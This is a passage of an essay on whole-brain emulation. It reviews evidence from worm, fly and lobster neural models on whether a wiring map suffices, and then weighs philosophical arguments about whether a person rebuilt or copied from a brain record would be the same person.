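The worm *C. elegans* should be easier to emulate, since it has only about 300 neurons and biologists have had its wiring map for decades. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well that map predicts how signals travel. They engineered worms so that light could activate one neuron at a time while a microscope tracked activity in the others. In 113 worms, they measured responses in 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the pairs in the head.

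Pairs that a model based on the wiring predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more than other pairs. Overall, though, the model's predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. They remained poor even after the team chose the best possible strength and sign for every connection on the map.

Part of the problem was that neurons also signal outside the synapses, by releasing neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that could not release these molecules normally, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. They also found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but apparently not in the mutants. Some neuropeptide signals took effect in less than a second, so they do more than slowly adjust the worm's mood or alertness.

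The worms were not entirely normal, since the team had immobilised them and the engineered strain is sluggish even when free to move. The model's assumptions about timing may also have been wrong. But one neuron, RID, strongly affected cells it connects to only weakly and indirectly, and that finding does not depend on any model.

This is strong evidence that a wiring map alone is not enough for a worm. It is weaker evidence about human brains, where neuropeptides have much farther to drift. It also doesn't show that the missing signals can't be recorded. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of them, based on the worm's anatomy and data on which neurons make each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it.

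Some worm models already produce realistic movement in a simulated body. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm, one of the most detailed, as a model of a specific kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the worm's nervous system.

### No individual's memory yet

Almost every fly feeds, grooms and walks without being taught. A model that reproduces these behaviors has captured something about fruit flies in general, but not necessarily anything about the individual fly whose brain was imaged. None of these fly or worm models has reproduced a memory that an individual animal learned. Eon says its fly model largely lacks learning and plasticity.

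One test could use flies, which can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. Researchers could train one fly to avoid smell A and another to avoid smell B, scan both brains, and build a model from each scan by the same rules. If each model avoided the smell its own fly had been trained to avoid, the difference must have come from the records. Repeating the test with many flies would rule out luck.

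Shiu's method might well fail the test because it estimates the strength of a connection by counting synapses. If learning made existing synapses stronger or weaker without changing their number, the memory would not appear in the model. An emulation of Anna built this way might be able to speak and eat but not remember the bad pasta in Lisbon.

### Why one map allows many kinds of activity

A simple example shows how much a wiring map leaves open. Suppose a group of neurons excite one another, x is their activity, and w is the total strength of their mutual excitation. If activity fades with a time constant T when nothing sustains it, then

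T dx/dt = −x + wx, so x(t) = x(0) exp((w − 1)t/T).

Let T be 20 milliseconds. If w is 0.9, the activity falls to about a third of its starting level in 200 milliseconds. If w is 1.1, it nearly triples in the same time, and if w is exactly 1, it stays constant. The wiring is the same in all three cases. An emulation of Anna might lose every thought as soon as it began if such connections were slightly too weak, or have a seizure if they were slightly too strong.

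In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran studied this problem with pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stands in for the real brain. A "student" network has the same connections but unknown cell and synapse properties, and learns to reproduce what the teacher does. The connections were often not enough to determine the activity, even when both networks performed the same task. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* summarizes this work and reports that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. If this holds for real brains, a laboratory would need to record only some of the neurons in Anna's brain before preserving it, but would have to do so while she was alive.

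Knowing the types of cells also helps. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons that help a fly see motion. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers for about 1.5 million connections. They trained 50 versions of the model to detect motion in video clips, without using recordings of neural activity.

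The ten versions that did best at the task agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, they correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. Both the wiring and the task were necessary. With random cell properties, the model still predicted these preferences well but poorly predicted which neurons respond to particular directions of motion. With only the average wiring between cell types, it predicted activity poorly.

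Doing the same for a person would be hard. The fly's visual system repeats almost the same circuit hundreds of times across the eye, and its task is easy to state. Lappalainen and colleagues assembled their map from several partial ones and assumed that the repeats were identical, which would erase anything unique to one fly. Anna's memories depend on such individual details, and nobody could write down what her brain does as a training goal.

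A model can also match a brain's activity but get its connections wrong. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, ten models trained without realistic limits on synaptic strength matched recorded firing rates about as well as models with those limits. But the two sets of models differed in which cells connected strongly to which, and in one group of neurons the pattern partly reversed. An emulation of Anna could match every recording from her last week and still have the wrong synapses for memories she did not recall that week.

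### Many settings for one rhythm

In lobsters, a small group of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating sequence of bursts that moves part of the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to very strong, and chose each neuron from five or six versions with different ion channels. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

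About 20 percent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, every feature was within the normal range. These circuits included every possible combination of neurons, and all but one of the synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum.

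A circuit can work properly without each property having one exact value, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to restore a brain. A moderate error in one synapse need not ruin the circuit's rhythm, especially if other properties compensate.

This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to work out a brain's properties from its behaviour. Hundreds of thousands of circuits behaved like a healthy lobster's, so we cannot tell from the rhythm which one a particular lobster has. Even when Prinz and colleagues required circuits to match a given model to within 10 percent on all 15 features, between 207 and 633 qualified, and most synapses could still take almost any strength. Circuits that look the same under normal conditions might also respond differently to a hormone or a drug.

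The properties also have to suit one another. Almost 98 percent of the combinations failed to produce a normal rhythm, and circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms if their neurons had different ion channels. A laboratory could get each property roughly right and still build a circuit that might not work, if it ignored how the properties compensate for one another. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that such circuits tolerate changes in their synapses better than changes in their neurons' ion channels. This is awkward for brain scanning because electron microscopes show synapses much better than ion channels.

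Nowotny and Rabinovich question in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built, because a model can include combinations that no lobster ever develops. But *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* found similar variation in a different kind of model. Its circuits had closely matched timing, yet seven of their 15 properties varied over more than 94 percent of the allowed range.

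The comparison with memory is also limited because all healthy lobsters need much the same rhythm, so any setting that produces it will do. Anna's memories, however, help distinguish her from other healthy people. Many settings would give her a working brain, but not all of them would restore her memories.

### Can a model leave out the chemistry?

So far, the missing information has been things a better scanner might record, such as synaptic strengths and ion channels. A deeper objection is that the list of things to record never ends, because every level of description depends on the one below it.

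Euan McLean's *Is the mind a program?* (2024) argues that a practical emulation needs a description of the brain that is simple enough to run on a computer, includes everything relevant to the mind, and is causally closed. A description is causally closed if its later states can be predicted without the details it omits. Patterns of spikes are simple enough but not causally closed, because many chemical and physical conditions affect when neurons fire.

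McLean's main example, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. An emulation would need more than ATP's average level, because ATP also carries signals between astrocytes, a type of glial cell that can influence neurons. Outside cells, it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and makes people sleepy. Neurons turn it into cyclic AMP, which can change their response to the next input in less than a second. Cyclic AMP also helps control calcium, which affects how much neurotransmitter a synapse releases. An emulation that includes ATP must then include whatever affects ATP, and whatever affects those things in turn.

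McLean thinks evolution makes this sort of entanglement likely. Computer engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. A brain never has to run on another brain's hardware, and natural selection modifies whatever is available without reorganizing it. McLean cites Cao and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith on the biology. The physicist Richard Jones makes the related argument that the brain's basic units of information processing are molecules, not neurons.

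However, natural selection should also favour circuits that are insensitive to exact molecular details, because brains have to keep working through fevers, missed meals and the constant random motion of their molecules. An animal whose decisions depended on exactly where each ATP molecule was would behave erratically.

Perfect closure is also too strict a requirement. As one reader replied to McLean, even a laptop lacks it, because a loose wire can change what the machine does. McLean accepts that closure comes in degrees. Suppose X is the state that an emulation tracks and Y is everything it leaves out. Statistical continuation allows Y to affect what happens next, as long as the probabilities of the next X are nearly the same for every likely Y.

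ATP probably passes this test if the emulation tracks its concentration. Neurons contain roughly 2 millimoles of ATP per litre, so a cubic micrometre holds about 1.2 million molecules. That number varies randomly by about 0.1 percent, so the positions of individual molecules should hardly matter. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons were divided into 1,000 compartments, recording one concentration per compartment would add about 10¹⁴ numbers, roughly as many as there are synapses.

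At rest, a spine with a volume of a tenth of a cubic micrometre may contain only about six free calcium ions, so chance greatly affects their number. An emulation could not treat the calcium concentration as a smooth quantity, but it could draw the number of ions at random with the right probabilities, as the simulated rat cortex did for synaptic noise. Noise therefore does not by itself prevent a process from being a computation.

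A detail may also affect firing without affecting thought. A second reader suggested that fluctuations in ATP might be errors that the brain's redundancy corrects. If so, an emulation could leave them out without harm: the neuron would fire at a slightly different moment, but Anna would still want the fish. To refute this, a critic would have to find a mechanism that an emulation omits and show that it plays a major part in some mental process.

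McLean reasonably replies that there are many candidate mechanisms and at least one probably matters. If there were 20 independent mechanisms, each with a 10 percent chance of mattering, the chance that at least one did would be 88 percent. But the emulation fails only if a mechanism that matters is also too hard to include. McLean thinks the difficulty would keep growing, because each new mechanism depends on others. The calculation for ATP suggests that the difficulty need not grow forever, since at some point the next detail changes the outcome less than the brain's own noise does.

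This question is still open for most of the mechanisms on the list. The worm experiments do not settle it even for neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues showed that neuropeptides carry signals missing from the wiring map, but they measured how activity spread through immobilised worms and did not test a mental process. A stronger test would block one mechanism at a time and check whether an animal's learning or decisions changed.

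### Inexact, costly or not conscious

Arguments from the brain's chemistry could support three conclusions, though they are often taken to show that minds cannot run on computers. One is that an emulation would be inexact. This is almost certainly true, and noise and chaos would make even an emulation of every molecule inexact. That rules out exact continuation but leaves the other two kinds of continuation possible.

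Another objection is that an emulation would need too much computing power. McLean estimates that no ordinary computer on Earth could simulate a brain atom by atom in real time. A coarser model needs far less computation. Updating 10¹⁴ concentrations ten thousand times a second would take 10¹⁸ updates per second, and the fastest supercomputers perform somewhat more than 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second. Each update would take several operations, so this is demanding but not absurd. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware limits for mammalian brains are now memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. Running a hundred times slower than a brain would also not make an emulation less possible in principle.

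The third conclusion, that an emulation would not be conscious, does not follow from the other two. McLean argues against the claim that a practical simulation would have the same conscious experience as the brain it copies. One reader objected that an imperfect copy could still be conscious, just as a person who is badly short of sleep is still conscious. McLean agrees that whether an imperfect copy could be conscious is a separate question.

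The philosopher John Searle gave a more direct argument against conscious computers. He argued that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to produce consciousness. Functionalists reply that simulating some processes does reproduce them. A simulated calculator, for example, really adds, because adding is a matter of how inputs lead to outputs. Searle's example doesn't settle whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition.

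On the other side, David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. If this were done to Anna, she would behave normally throughout and keep saying that the fish smells good. If her experience faded along the way, she would be completely wrong about what she was feeling, even though nothing had disturbed her reasoning. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that her experience would remain.

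His argument gives some support to the idea that machines could be conscious, but it assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does for its neighbours, including the chemical signalling that Cao describes. The chips also affect one another physically, much as neurons do, while a conventional computer stores the whole brain as numbers in memory. According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical machine, so a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran. Critics reject that conclusion. No accepted test could show who is right, and an accurate emulation of Anna would say that it was conscious in either case.

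*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on brain preservation. They thought whole brain emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, but disagreed about whether it would really revive anyone. They thought molecular nanotechnology, which might repair or rebuild tissue molecule by molecule, was almost as likely to be feasible.

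If computers cannot be conscious, a rebuilt biological brain still could be. It would have real ATP, calcium and neuropeptides, so neither Searle's argument nor Tononi's theory would count against it. The record might also be simpler in one respect, because living cells regulate their own ATP and calcium. A laboratory could start Anna's cells with roughly the right levels and let the cells adjust them, but the cells could not restore synaptic strengths missing from the record.

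## Thought experiments about whether the restored person is the same

Suppose a laboratory can rebuild a living person from a record. It records Anna on Monday, before she leaves for a week of climbing. On Tuesday she promises to lend her sister money. On Thursday she dents a parked car and drives away, and on Friday she falls and dies. The laboratory then uses Monday's record to build a new body and brain out of living tissue. The woman who wakes remembers packing her ropes and thinks it is still Monday.

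People can agree about what this woman is like and still disagree about whether she is Anna, because "the same" has two meanings. Two new coins of the same kind are qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, but they are still two coins. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. A child and the adult she becomes are numerically identical, though they are not much alike.

Changing the story shows how the theories differ. Anna might come home safely and meet the woman made from the record. The laboratory might make two women from the record after Anna's death. Rescuers might find Anna frozen in the snow, in a state that allows the laboratory to revive her own body. Or the record might contain a few mistakes.

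### Psychology and the body

According to the psychological view, a later person is Anna if her memories, character and intentions depend in the right way on Anna's. The woman restored from the record seems to qualify, since hers come from Anna's.

Bernard Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, describes a case that appears to support this view. A machine extracts the information from two people's brains and puts each person's information into the other's brain. Beforehand, the experimenter tells them that one body will afterwards receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks each person to choose selfishly which body gets which. It seems sensible for the first person to choose the money for the second person's body, because whoever wakes in that body will remember making the choice and be glad of it. It is natural to say that the two people have swapped bodies.

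Williams then retells half of the story. Someone says that he will torture you tomorrow, and that he will erase your memories first. He then adds that he will change your character, give you false memories, make those memories match another person's, and copy them directly from that person's brain. You would be frightened from the start, and none of the additions seems to be a reason to stop. Yet together, the changes he plans to make to your brain are exactly those the machine made in the first story.

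Ninan (2021) says in *Williams on the self and the future* that the case supports the bodily view when we imagine it happening to ourselves and the psychological view when we imagine it from outside. Since the events are the same, at least one of these reactions must be misleading, which is a reason to be careful with every thought experiment about Anna.

Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that identity follows the body, without relying on fear. We seem to be material things, specifically animals. A material thing can gradually replace all its matter, as animals do, but it cannot survive losing all of it at once. Sending a complete description of a dog by telegraph would let someone at the other end build a similar dog, but the first dog would stay where it was. Likewise, Anna's body stays on the mountain, and the woman in the laboratory is a new person who wrongly believes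 that she had a childhood.

Olson also asks how a laboratory could choose between reviving someone and merely copying him. He imagines two societies that own the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein back, while the British one wants only a replica to question, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough for philosophy. Both would have to follow exactly the same procedure. If that procedure brings back the original, nobody could make only a replica of him, although originals and replicas of other objects clearly differ.

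Brain transplants are a problem for the animal view. If surgeons moved Anna's brain into another body, most people would say that Anna had a new body. On the animal view, she probably stays behind as a body without a brain, and someone else wakes up remembering her life. Some philosophers avoid this by saying that we are brains, but on that view the woman restored from the record is still not Anna.

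### The duplication argument

Suppose Anna is dead and the laboratory makes two women from Monday's record. Let A be Anna on Monday, and let B and C be the two women. The duplication argument runs as follows:

1. If rebuilding someone from a record is enough to bring her back, then B = A and C = A.
2. Identity is symmetric and transitive, so if B = A and C = A, then B = C.
3. But B ≠ C, because they are in different rooms and one can sleep while the other is awake.
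4. Therefore, rebuilding someone from a record is not enough to bring her back.

Saying that only B is Anna doesn't help, because B and C came from the same record by the same process, so nothing could make B a better candidate than C.

The argument needs one more premise to show that even a single copy would not be Anna. The premise is that whether B is Anna depends only on Anna, B and the connection between them. That connection is the same whether or not the laboratory also makes C. So if B is not Anna when C exists, she would not be Anna without C either.

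The duplication argument is a good objection to the claim that rebuilding always preserves numerical identity, but it does not favour bodily accounts of identity over psychological ones, because bodies can divide too. People can live with one hemisphere of the brain, so we can imagine surgeons transplanting Anna's two hemispheres into different bodies. An amoeba splits into two equally good successors, and if the mere possibility of dividing ruled out survival, no amoeba would last from one minute to the next. Olson accepts that the duplication argument is not very deep, and relies on material continuity instead.

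### Letting a rival make the difference

Many defenders of the psychological view reject the extra premise. They say a later person is Anna only if Anna's psychology has not branched, so a single copy would be Anna, but if there were two copies, both would be new people.

Olson objects that this is arbitrary, because making C does nothing to B. The rule gives an even stranger result if Anna comes home from her climb and meets the woman restored from the record. Monday's Anna then has two psychological successors, so the rule implies that she no longer exists, though the laboratory only gave her a painless scan. Olson adds that if Martians were secretly scanning and copying him now, the rule implies that he would cease to exist mid-sentence and nobody would notice.

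The philosopher Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory avoids this result. Under this theory, a later person is Anna if she is continuous enough with Anna and more so than anyone else. The climber who comes home has both Anna's body and her uninterrupted mental life, so she is Anna and the copy is not. If Anna is dead, a single copy is the closest continuer, but if there are two equally good copies, they tie and neither is Anna.

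Nozick defended this dependence on rivals with a story about the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. Suppose a few members kept meeting in Istanbul, believing all the others were dead. They could reasonably say they were the Vienna Circle. If they later learned that a larger group had been meeting in America all along, they might have to admit that the American group was the Vienna Circle.

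The example shows that the identity of some things can depend on whether they have rivals. But a discussion group exists partly because people agree to count it as one, and it is harder to believe that Anna's survival could depend on events in a building she has never heard of. The theory also gives tiny errors too much weight. Two rebuilt brains would never be exactly alike, so if B had slightly more faulty synapses than C, C would be Anna and B would not. Nozick's defenders could treat near ties as ties, but they would then need to say how small the difference must be.

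David Lewis gave a different reply, which keeps the ordinary logic of identity. He thought of a person as a series of stages spread over time, much as a railway line is a series of stretches of track. Two lines can share track and later separate. In the same way, B and C are two people who shared all their stages until Monday. Since they were never one person, no single person has to be identical to both of them.

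Olson thinks this may be the best way to defend uploading, but it has the odd consequence that the number of people who packed Anna's ropes on Monday depends on how many copies the laboratory makes on Saturday. Olson's own objection is that stages belong to one person only if the earlier stages have reason to care about the later ones as people care about their own futures. He doubts Anna would have such a reason to care about a copy.

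One might also say that B and C are the same person, in the way that two printed volumes can be the same novel. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could preserve someone only if a mind is, like a novel, an abstract object that can have many instances. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* also uses the distinction between a type and its instances to allow a person to branch.

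Olson replies that an abstract pattern, such as the pattern of words in *Moby-Dick*, cannot do anything or change. Anna falls asleep and changes her mind about dinner, so she is more plausibly a particular thing that has a pattern. In that case, two things with the same pattern are two people.

### Caring about something other than identity

Derek Parfit accepted that neither of two equal successors would be the original person, but he denied that this would be as bad as dying. His main argument starts with a person, Anna, who would survive if surgeons destroyed one hemisphere of her brain and successfully transplanted the other. Parfit argued that if they instead transplanted both successfully, into two bodies, she would lose nothing that she had in the first case, so the second success could not make the outcome as bad as dying.

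He concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which can hold between one person and several successors. Identity also requires that there be only one successor, a condition that seems too trivial to make the difference between life and death. So on Monday, Anna should regard the prospect of two copies as about as good as that of one. The copies might disagree over her flat, her job and her sister's attention, but these would be practical problems, like those of unexpectedly having a twin.

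The psychiatrist Michael Cerullo goes further and argues that Anna's consciousness would continue in both copies, a view he calls branching identity. His evidence comes from patients who have had most of the connections between their hemispheres cut. In some tests, these patients seem to have two separate centres of consciousness. Since people survive with either hemisphere alone, Cerullo thinks the simplest explanation is that both centres continue the original person. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these patients have two minds, so the evidence is weaker than he suggests.

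Cerullo's view is contradictory if "continues" means "is numerically identical to", as the duplication argument shows. If it means a relation that one person can have to two successors, the view is consistent but close to Parfit's, except that Cerullo thinks Parfit leaves out conscious experience.

Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends branching identity in the hardest case, where the original is still alive. It argues that the streams of consciousness in the old brain and the copy both continue the earlier one, whereas people usually assume that the earlier stream stays in the old brain and a new one starts in the copy. This would not mean that the climber who comes home can feel what the copy feels, since the two share a past but have no present connection.

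Olson tests such claims with another choice about torture. Suppose kidnappers are about to scan you, create a psychological duplicate in a computer, and then torture either the duplicate or the person with your present body. You may choose which, and you care only about yourself. If copying preserved everything that matters, you should be indifferent. Olson would strongly prefer them to torture the duplicate, and suspects most people would agree.

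The kidnappers ask before the scan, which matters because afterwards the person choosing would already be on one branch, and even Cerullo would expect that person to favour the existing body. A preference for the existing body before the scan does count against Parfit and Cerullo. But people evolved a strong concern for their own bodies in a world without copies, and Williams's two stories show how easily such reactions change with the way a case is described. Olson himself says he is not very confident about this.

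The theories disagree most about cases with more than one candidate:

| Case | Psychological view with no branching | Animal view | Closest continuer | Parfit | Branching identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna dead, one copy | Copy is Anna | Anna is dead | Copy is Anna | Most of what matters continues | Copy continues Anna |
| Anna alive, one copy | Neither is Anna | Climber is Anna | Climber is Anna | Both continue what mattered on Monday | Both continue Monday's Anna |
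| Anna dead, two copies | Neither is Anna | Neither is Anna | Neither, if they tie | About as good as one copy | Both continue Anna |
| Anna's own body revived | Anna | Anna, if the same animal lives again | Anna | What matters continues | Anna |
| One copy, slightly wrong | Anna, if enough is right | Not Anna | Anna, if close enough | Slightly less continues | Continues Anna, if at least half is right |

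### Replacing neurons one at a time

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper, discusses uploading a mind by gradually replacing the brain's parts or by scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Chalmers thinks the gradual method is safer. He imagines surgeons replacing one percent of a person's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It seems unlikely that any single operation would kill the patient. If the patient is the same person before and after each operation, then by transitivity the person who remains after a hundred months is the original. This argument for survival uses the same logic that causes trouble when there are two copies.

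A critic can compare gradually replacing a patient's brain with removing grains of sand from a heap. No single grain seems to matter, yet eventually the heap is gone. But a heap visibly shrinks, whereas the patient's memory, character and behaviour stay the same throughout, which weakens the comparison. Anyone who thinks that the patient gradually disappears has to say what is disappearing. The obvious answer is living brain tissue, but losing it matters only if the bodily view is correct.

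Suppose the laboratory replaces Anna's brain in this way, using new living neurons to avoid doubts about machines. It could replace one percent a month, ten percent an hour, or half the brain in each of two operations. It could also replace the whole brain in one operation while she is unconscious, which closely resembles destroying her brain and building a copy after a pause. If every procedure produces the same brain, the psychological view gives no reason to think speed matters.

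Material continuity gives a reason to distinguish the slower procedures from the single operation. In the slower procedures, some old tissue always works alongside the new, whereas the single operation leaves none. Similarly, we would say that a ship survives the replacement of every plank over thirty years, but not that it survives if its owner burns it and builds another from the plans. Still, it is hard to believe that Anna would survive two operations an hour apart but not a single operation, if she slept throughout and woke in the same state either way.

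Olson points out that it is much harder to make gradual replacement produce two rival successors. It is still possible, though. In an old puzzle about the ship of Theseus, someone collects the discarded planks and builds a second ship from them. A laboratory could likewise preserve each piece of Anna's brain it removed and later reassemble the pieces. If the replacement took a hundred months, the reassembled brain would be a patchwork, with the memories in some pieces ending eight years earlier than in others, and it might not work at all. If the replacement took a single day, the pieces would fit together much better, and there would be two good candidates for being Anna.

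Another possible difference is that gradual replacement keeps the brain active. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, argues that this doesn't matter. He distinguishes a "point of view" self, a person's moment-to-moment experience, from a "memory" self, everything the person has learned, including skills and ways of seeing. Surgeons have stopped patients' brain activity by cooling them, and the patients woke as themselves. Hayworth concludes that the memory self makes someone the same person, and that a copy with the same memory self would be that person.

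The surgery shows that people can survive a pause in their point of view. But the patients kept their own brains, so Olson could accept this and still deny that a copy of a patient would be the same person.

### Lost days, long gaps and small mistakes

Even if copying can preserve a person, Anna's copy will continue her life only from Monday, when the record was made. Nothing she thought or did between Tuesday and Friday affected it, so it will not know about the fall, the promise or the view from the ridge. As she falls on Friday, she may therefore take little comfort from the record.

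Parfit compared a situation like this with taking one of the sleeping pills that leave people awake for a while but prevent them from later remembering that period. Someone still awake after taking such a pill is on a short branch of mental life that will soon end, and the person who wakes in the morning will continue from an earlier point. Few people regard falling asleep then as death.

The comparison makes four lost days seem less serious, but it is not exact. The pill leaves the brain in place, and the forgotten evening may still affect the person's mood, habits or unconscious knowledge. Anna's four lost days do not affect the copy unless other people tell her about them.

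Physical and biological measurements let us compare the size of the loss with ordinary change. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, Anna could take in at most about 3.5 million bits in four days, or less than half a megabyte. The physical changes would be larger. If dendritic spines in her hippocampus last ten days on average, as some experiments on mice suggest, about a third of Monday's spines would be gone by Friday even without an accident. The climber who comes home would therefore differ from Monday's Anna far more than a good copy would, so the copy would be the better candidate if physical similarity were the test.

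Similarity therefore cannot be the only test. The climber who comes home has changed through ordinary learning and forgetting, which people generally accept as compatible with remaining the same person. Small errors in a copy, like the brain's own noise, cannot disqualify it just because they are differences. But an error that made Anna cruel, or erased her memories of her sister, would matter even if it involved only a few synapses.

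The length of the gap between recording and restoration matters less than the loss of memories. If a record does not decay, a brain built from it after a year starts in the same state as one built after a minute. Chalmers says that rebuilding someone from old brain scans is much like ordinary uploading from a scan, except for the delay and perhaps the original's continued life in the meantime. After a long gap, the copy might find that her sister had died or that her own Portuguese sounded old-fashioned, but a person waking from a long coma would face the same difficulties.

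Olson mentions another reason to think that a gap is fatal, which is Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider's argument that material things cannot stop existing and then start again, though he says he cannot understand their case for it. A watch that a repairer takes apart and reassembles seems to be the same watch, but the repairer keeps the pieces, so this is closer to reviving Anna's frozen body than to building a new one from a record.

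In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) asks how restoring someone from a backup would affect promises and punishment. He imagines a conscious robot who dies while parachuting and is restored a week later from a five-month-old backup. She had promised to give lectures, but the backup doesn't include that memory. Schwitzgebel thinks she should perhaps keep a promise made in the missing five months, but perhaps not one made in a missing five years. If the only backup dated from early childhood, her loss would be much more like death.

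He also considers crimes committed after the backup was made. The restored robot could argue that if someone had switched her on as soon as the backup existed, nobody would blame her for what the other robot did afterwards, and that a few months in storage should make no difference. In Anna's case, this is a good argument against punishing the copy for driving away from the dented car, but a weaker one against making her pay for the repair. If she inherits Anna's flat and savings, she can reasonably inherit Anna's debts too, including the loan promised to her sister.

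These cases suggest that survival comes in degrees. A series of records, each slightly worse than the last, could run from a perfect record of Anna to one that contains nothing of her. It is hard to believe that changing a single synapse somewhere along the series would turn Anna into a stranger. Cerullo sets the minimum for survival at half of the original's psychological structure, because people can survive with half a brain, but nobody knows how to measure what fraction of that structure remains.

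Williams denied that survival could be a matter of degree. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) explains that he relied on fear. If Anna learns that someone will torture the woman who wakes from a half-correct record, she wants to know whether she will feel the pain. Being told that the answer is indeterminate does not help her, because she cannot imagine pain that is neither hers nor someone else's. This shows that partial survival is very hard to apply to oneself, but there may still be no definite answer for some records in the series, since facts about the world need not fit people's emotions about them.

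### Aaronson's puzzles about copies

The climber with a backup is one of several examples in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. Aaronson also imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a new body. This avoids a dangerous journey of many months, but it leaves the original traveller on Earth. Would anyone agree to the trip knowing that someone would then painlessly shoot the original? If the original stays alive, why would the traveller expect to wake up on Mars? If waking up on Earth and on Mars are equally likely, would making a thousand copies on Mars raise the chance of waking up there?

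On the animal view, the traveller always stays on Earth, however many copies are made. On the branching view, asking where the traveller will wake wrongly assumes that there is only one such place, because a stream of consciousness continues in each. That may be correct, but it gives the traveller no obvious way to decide how strongly to expect to wake on Mars. The problem would not arise if the machine had to send unknown quantum states, because quantum teleportation destroys the original state.

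Aaronson adapts a purer version of the puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. You lie anaesthetised in a white hospital room while an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she wakes you. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each in an identical white room. When you wake in a white room, what odds should you give that the coin landed heads?

Many people say the odds are even, because the coin was fair and you were certain to wake in a white room either way. Others say the odds are a thousand to one in favour of heads, because heads puts a thousand people in your position and tails puts only one. Aaronson then changes the colours so that if the coin lands heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue and one is white, and you wake in a white room.

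Somebody who gave even odds before must now think heads very unlikely. With a prior probability of ½ for heads, and a chance of 1/1,000 of being in the white room if it landed heads, Bayes' rule gives

P(heads | white) = (½ × 1/1,000) / (½ × 1/1,000 + ½ × 1) = 1/1,001.

Someone who earlier gave odds of a thousand to one now divides them by a thousand and gets even odds. Each answer therefore makes the number of copies affect the odds in one version of the experiment, so nobody can avoid the issue by insisting that copies are irrelevant to a coin toss.

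Part of the disagreement in the first version may be about how the bet pays out. If every copy places a bet and keeps the winnings, and you care about the total, you should act as though heads were a thousand times more likely than tails. If the experimenter pays out only once however many copies there are, you should treat heads and tails as equally likely. The payout rule determines how you should bet, but some philosophers think it leaves open what you should believe.

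Aaronson notes that none of these puzzles would arise if physics made minds impossible to copy, which is one reason he takes that possibility seriously. A commenter in *Scott Aaronson on free will* replies that a mind we knew to be copyable would face the same puzzles and could not solve them by declaring itself uncopyable, so they must have another solution. This seems right, and the puzzles give people a reason to hope that minds cannot be copied without being evidence that brains contain anything uncopyable.

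Aaronson also asks whether it would be wrong to delete a copy. He objects to destroying anything valuable and irreplaceable, and thinks this is part of why murder is wrong. Deleting the last copy of an emulated person would therefore be murder. If other copies exist, the deleted one can be restored, so deleting it is at worst like property damage.

Exolymph (2016) quotes a later version, in which Aaronson says that deleting five of ten copies of an AI program would be at most like assault or a misdemeanour. The newsletter objects by imagining ten conscious copies of its author. Each has its own mind, and killing five of them would obviously be wrong. A copy about to die would take little comfort in knowing that five similar people will be alive tomorrow.

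The objection is strongest once the copies have lived apart. If B has spent a year in Lisbon and C has spent it in Oslo, neither is a backup of the other. By Aaronson's own standard, killing B would destroy a year of memories that nobody can replace. Ordinary noise would make the two brains begin to diverge within a fraction of a second, though differences that seemed important would take longer to appear. Deleting a stored record that has never run is different, because the record has no experiences and nobody would lose a future.

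Aaronson's view is most plausible for emulations that run in perfect step, with the same inputs and the same random numbers. Kent asks whether living the same life *N* times is *N* times as valuable as living it once, or only about as valuable. If the repeats add no value, stopping one does not reduce the total. Aaronson says that deleting the last copy is wrong because society loses a unique store of knowledge and experience, not because a consciousness ends. But that would give no reason to spare a conscious person in a sealed computer from whom nobody else could ever learn anything.

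### What philosophers think

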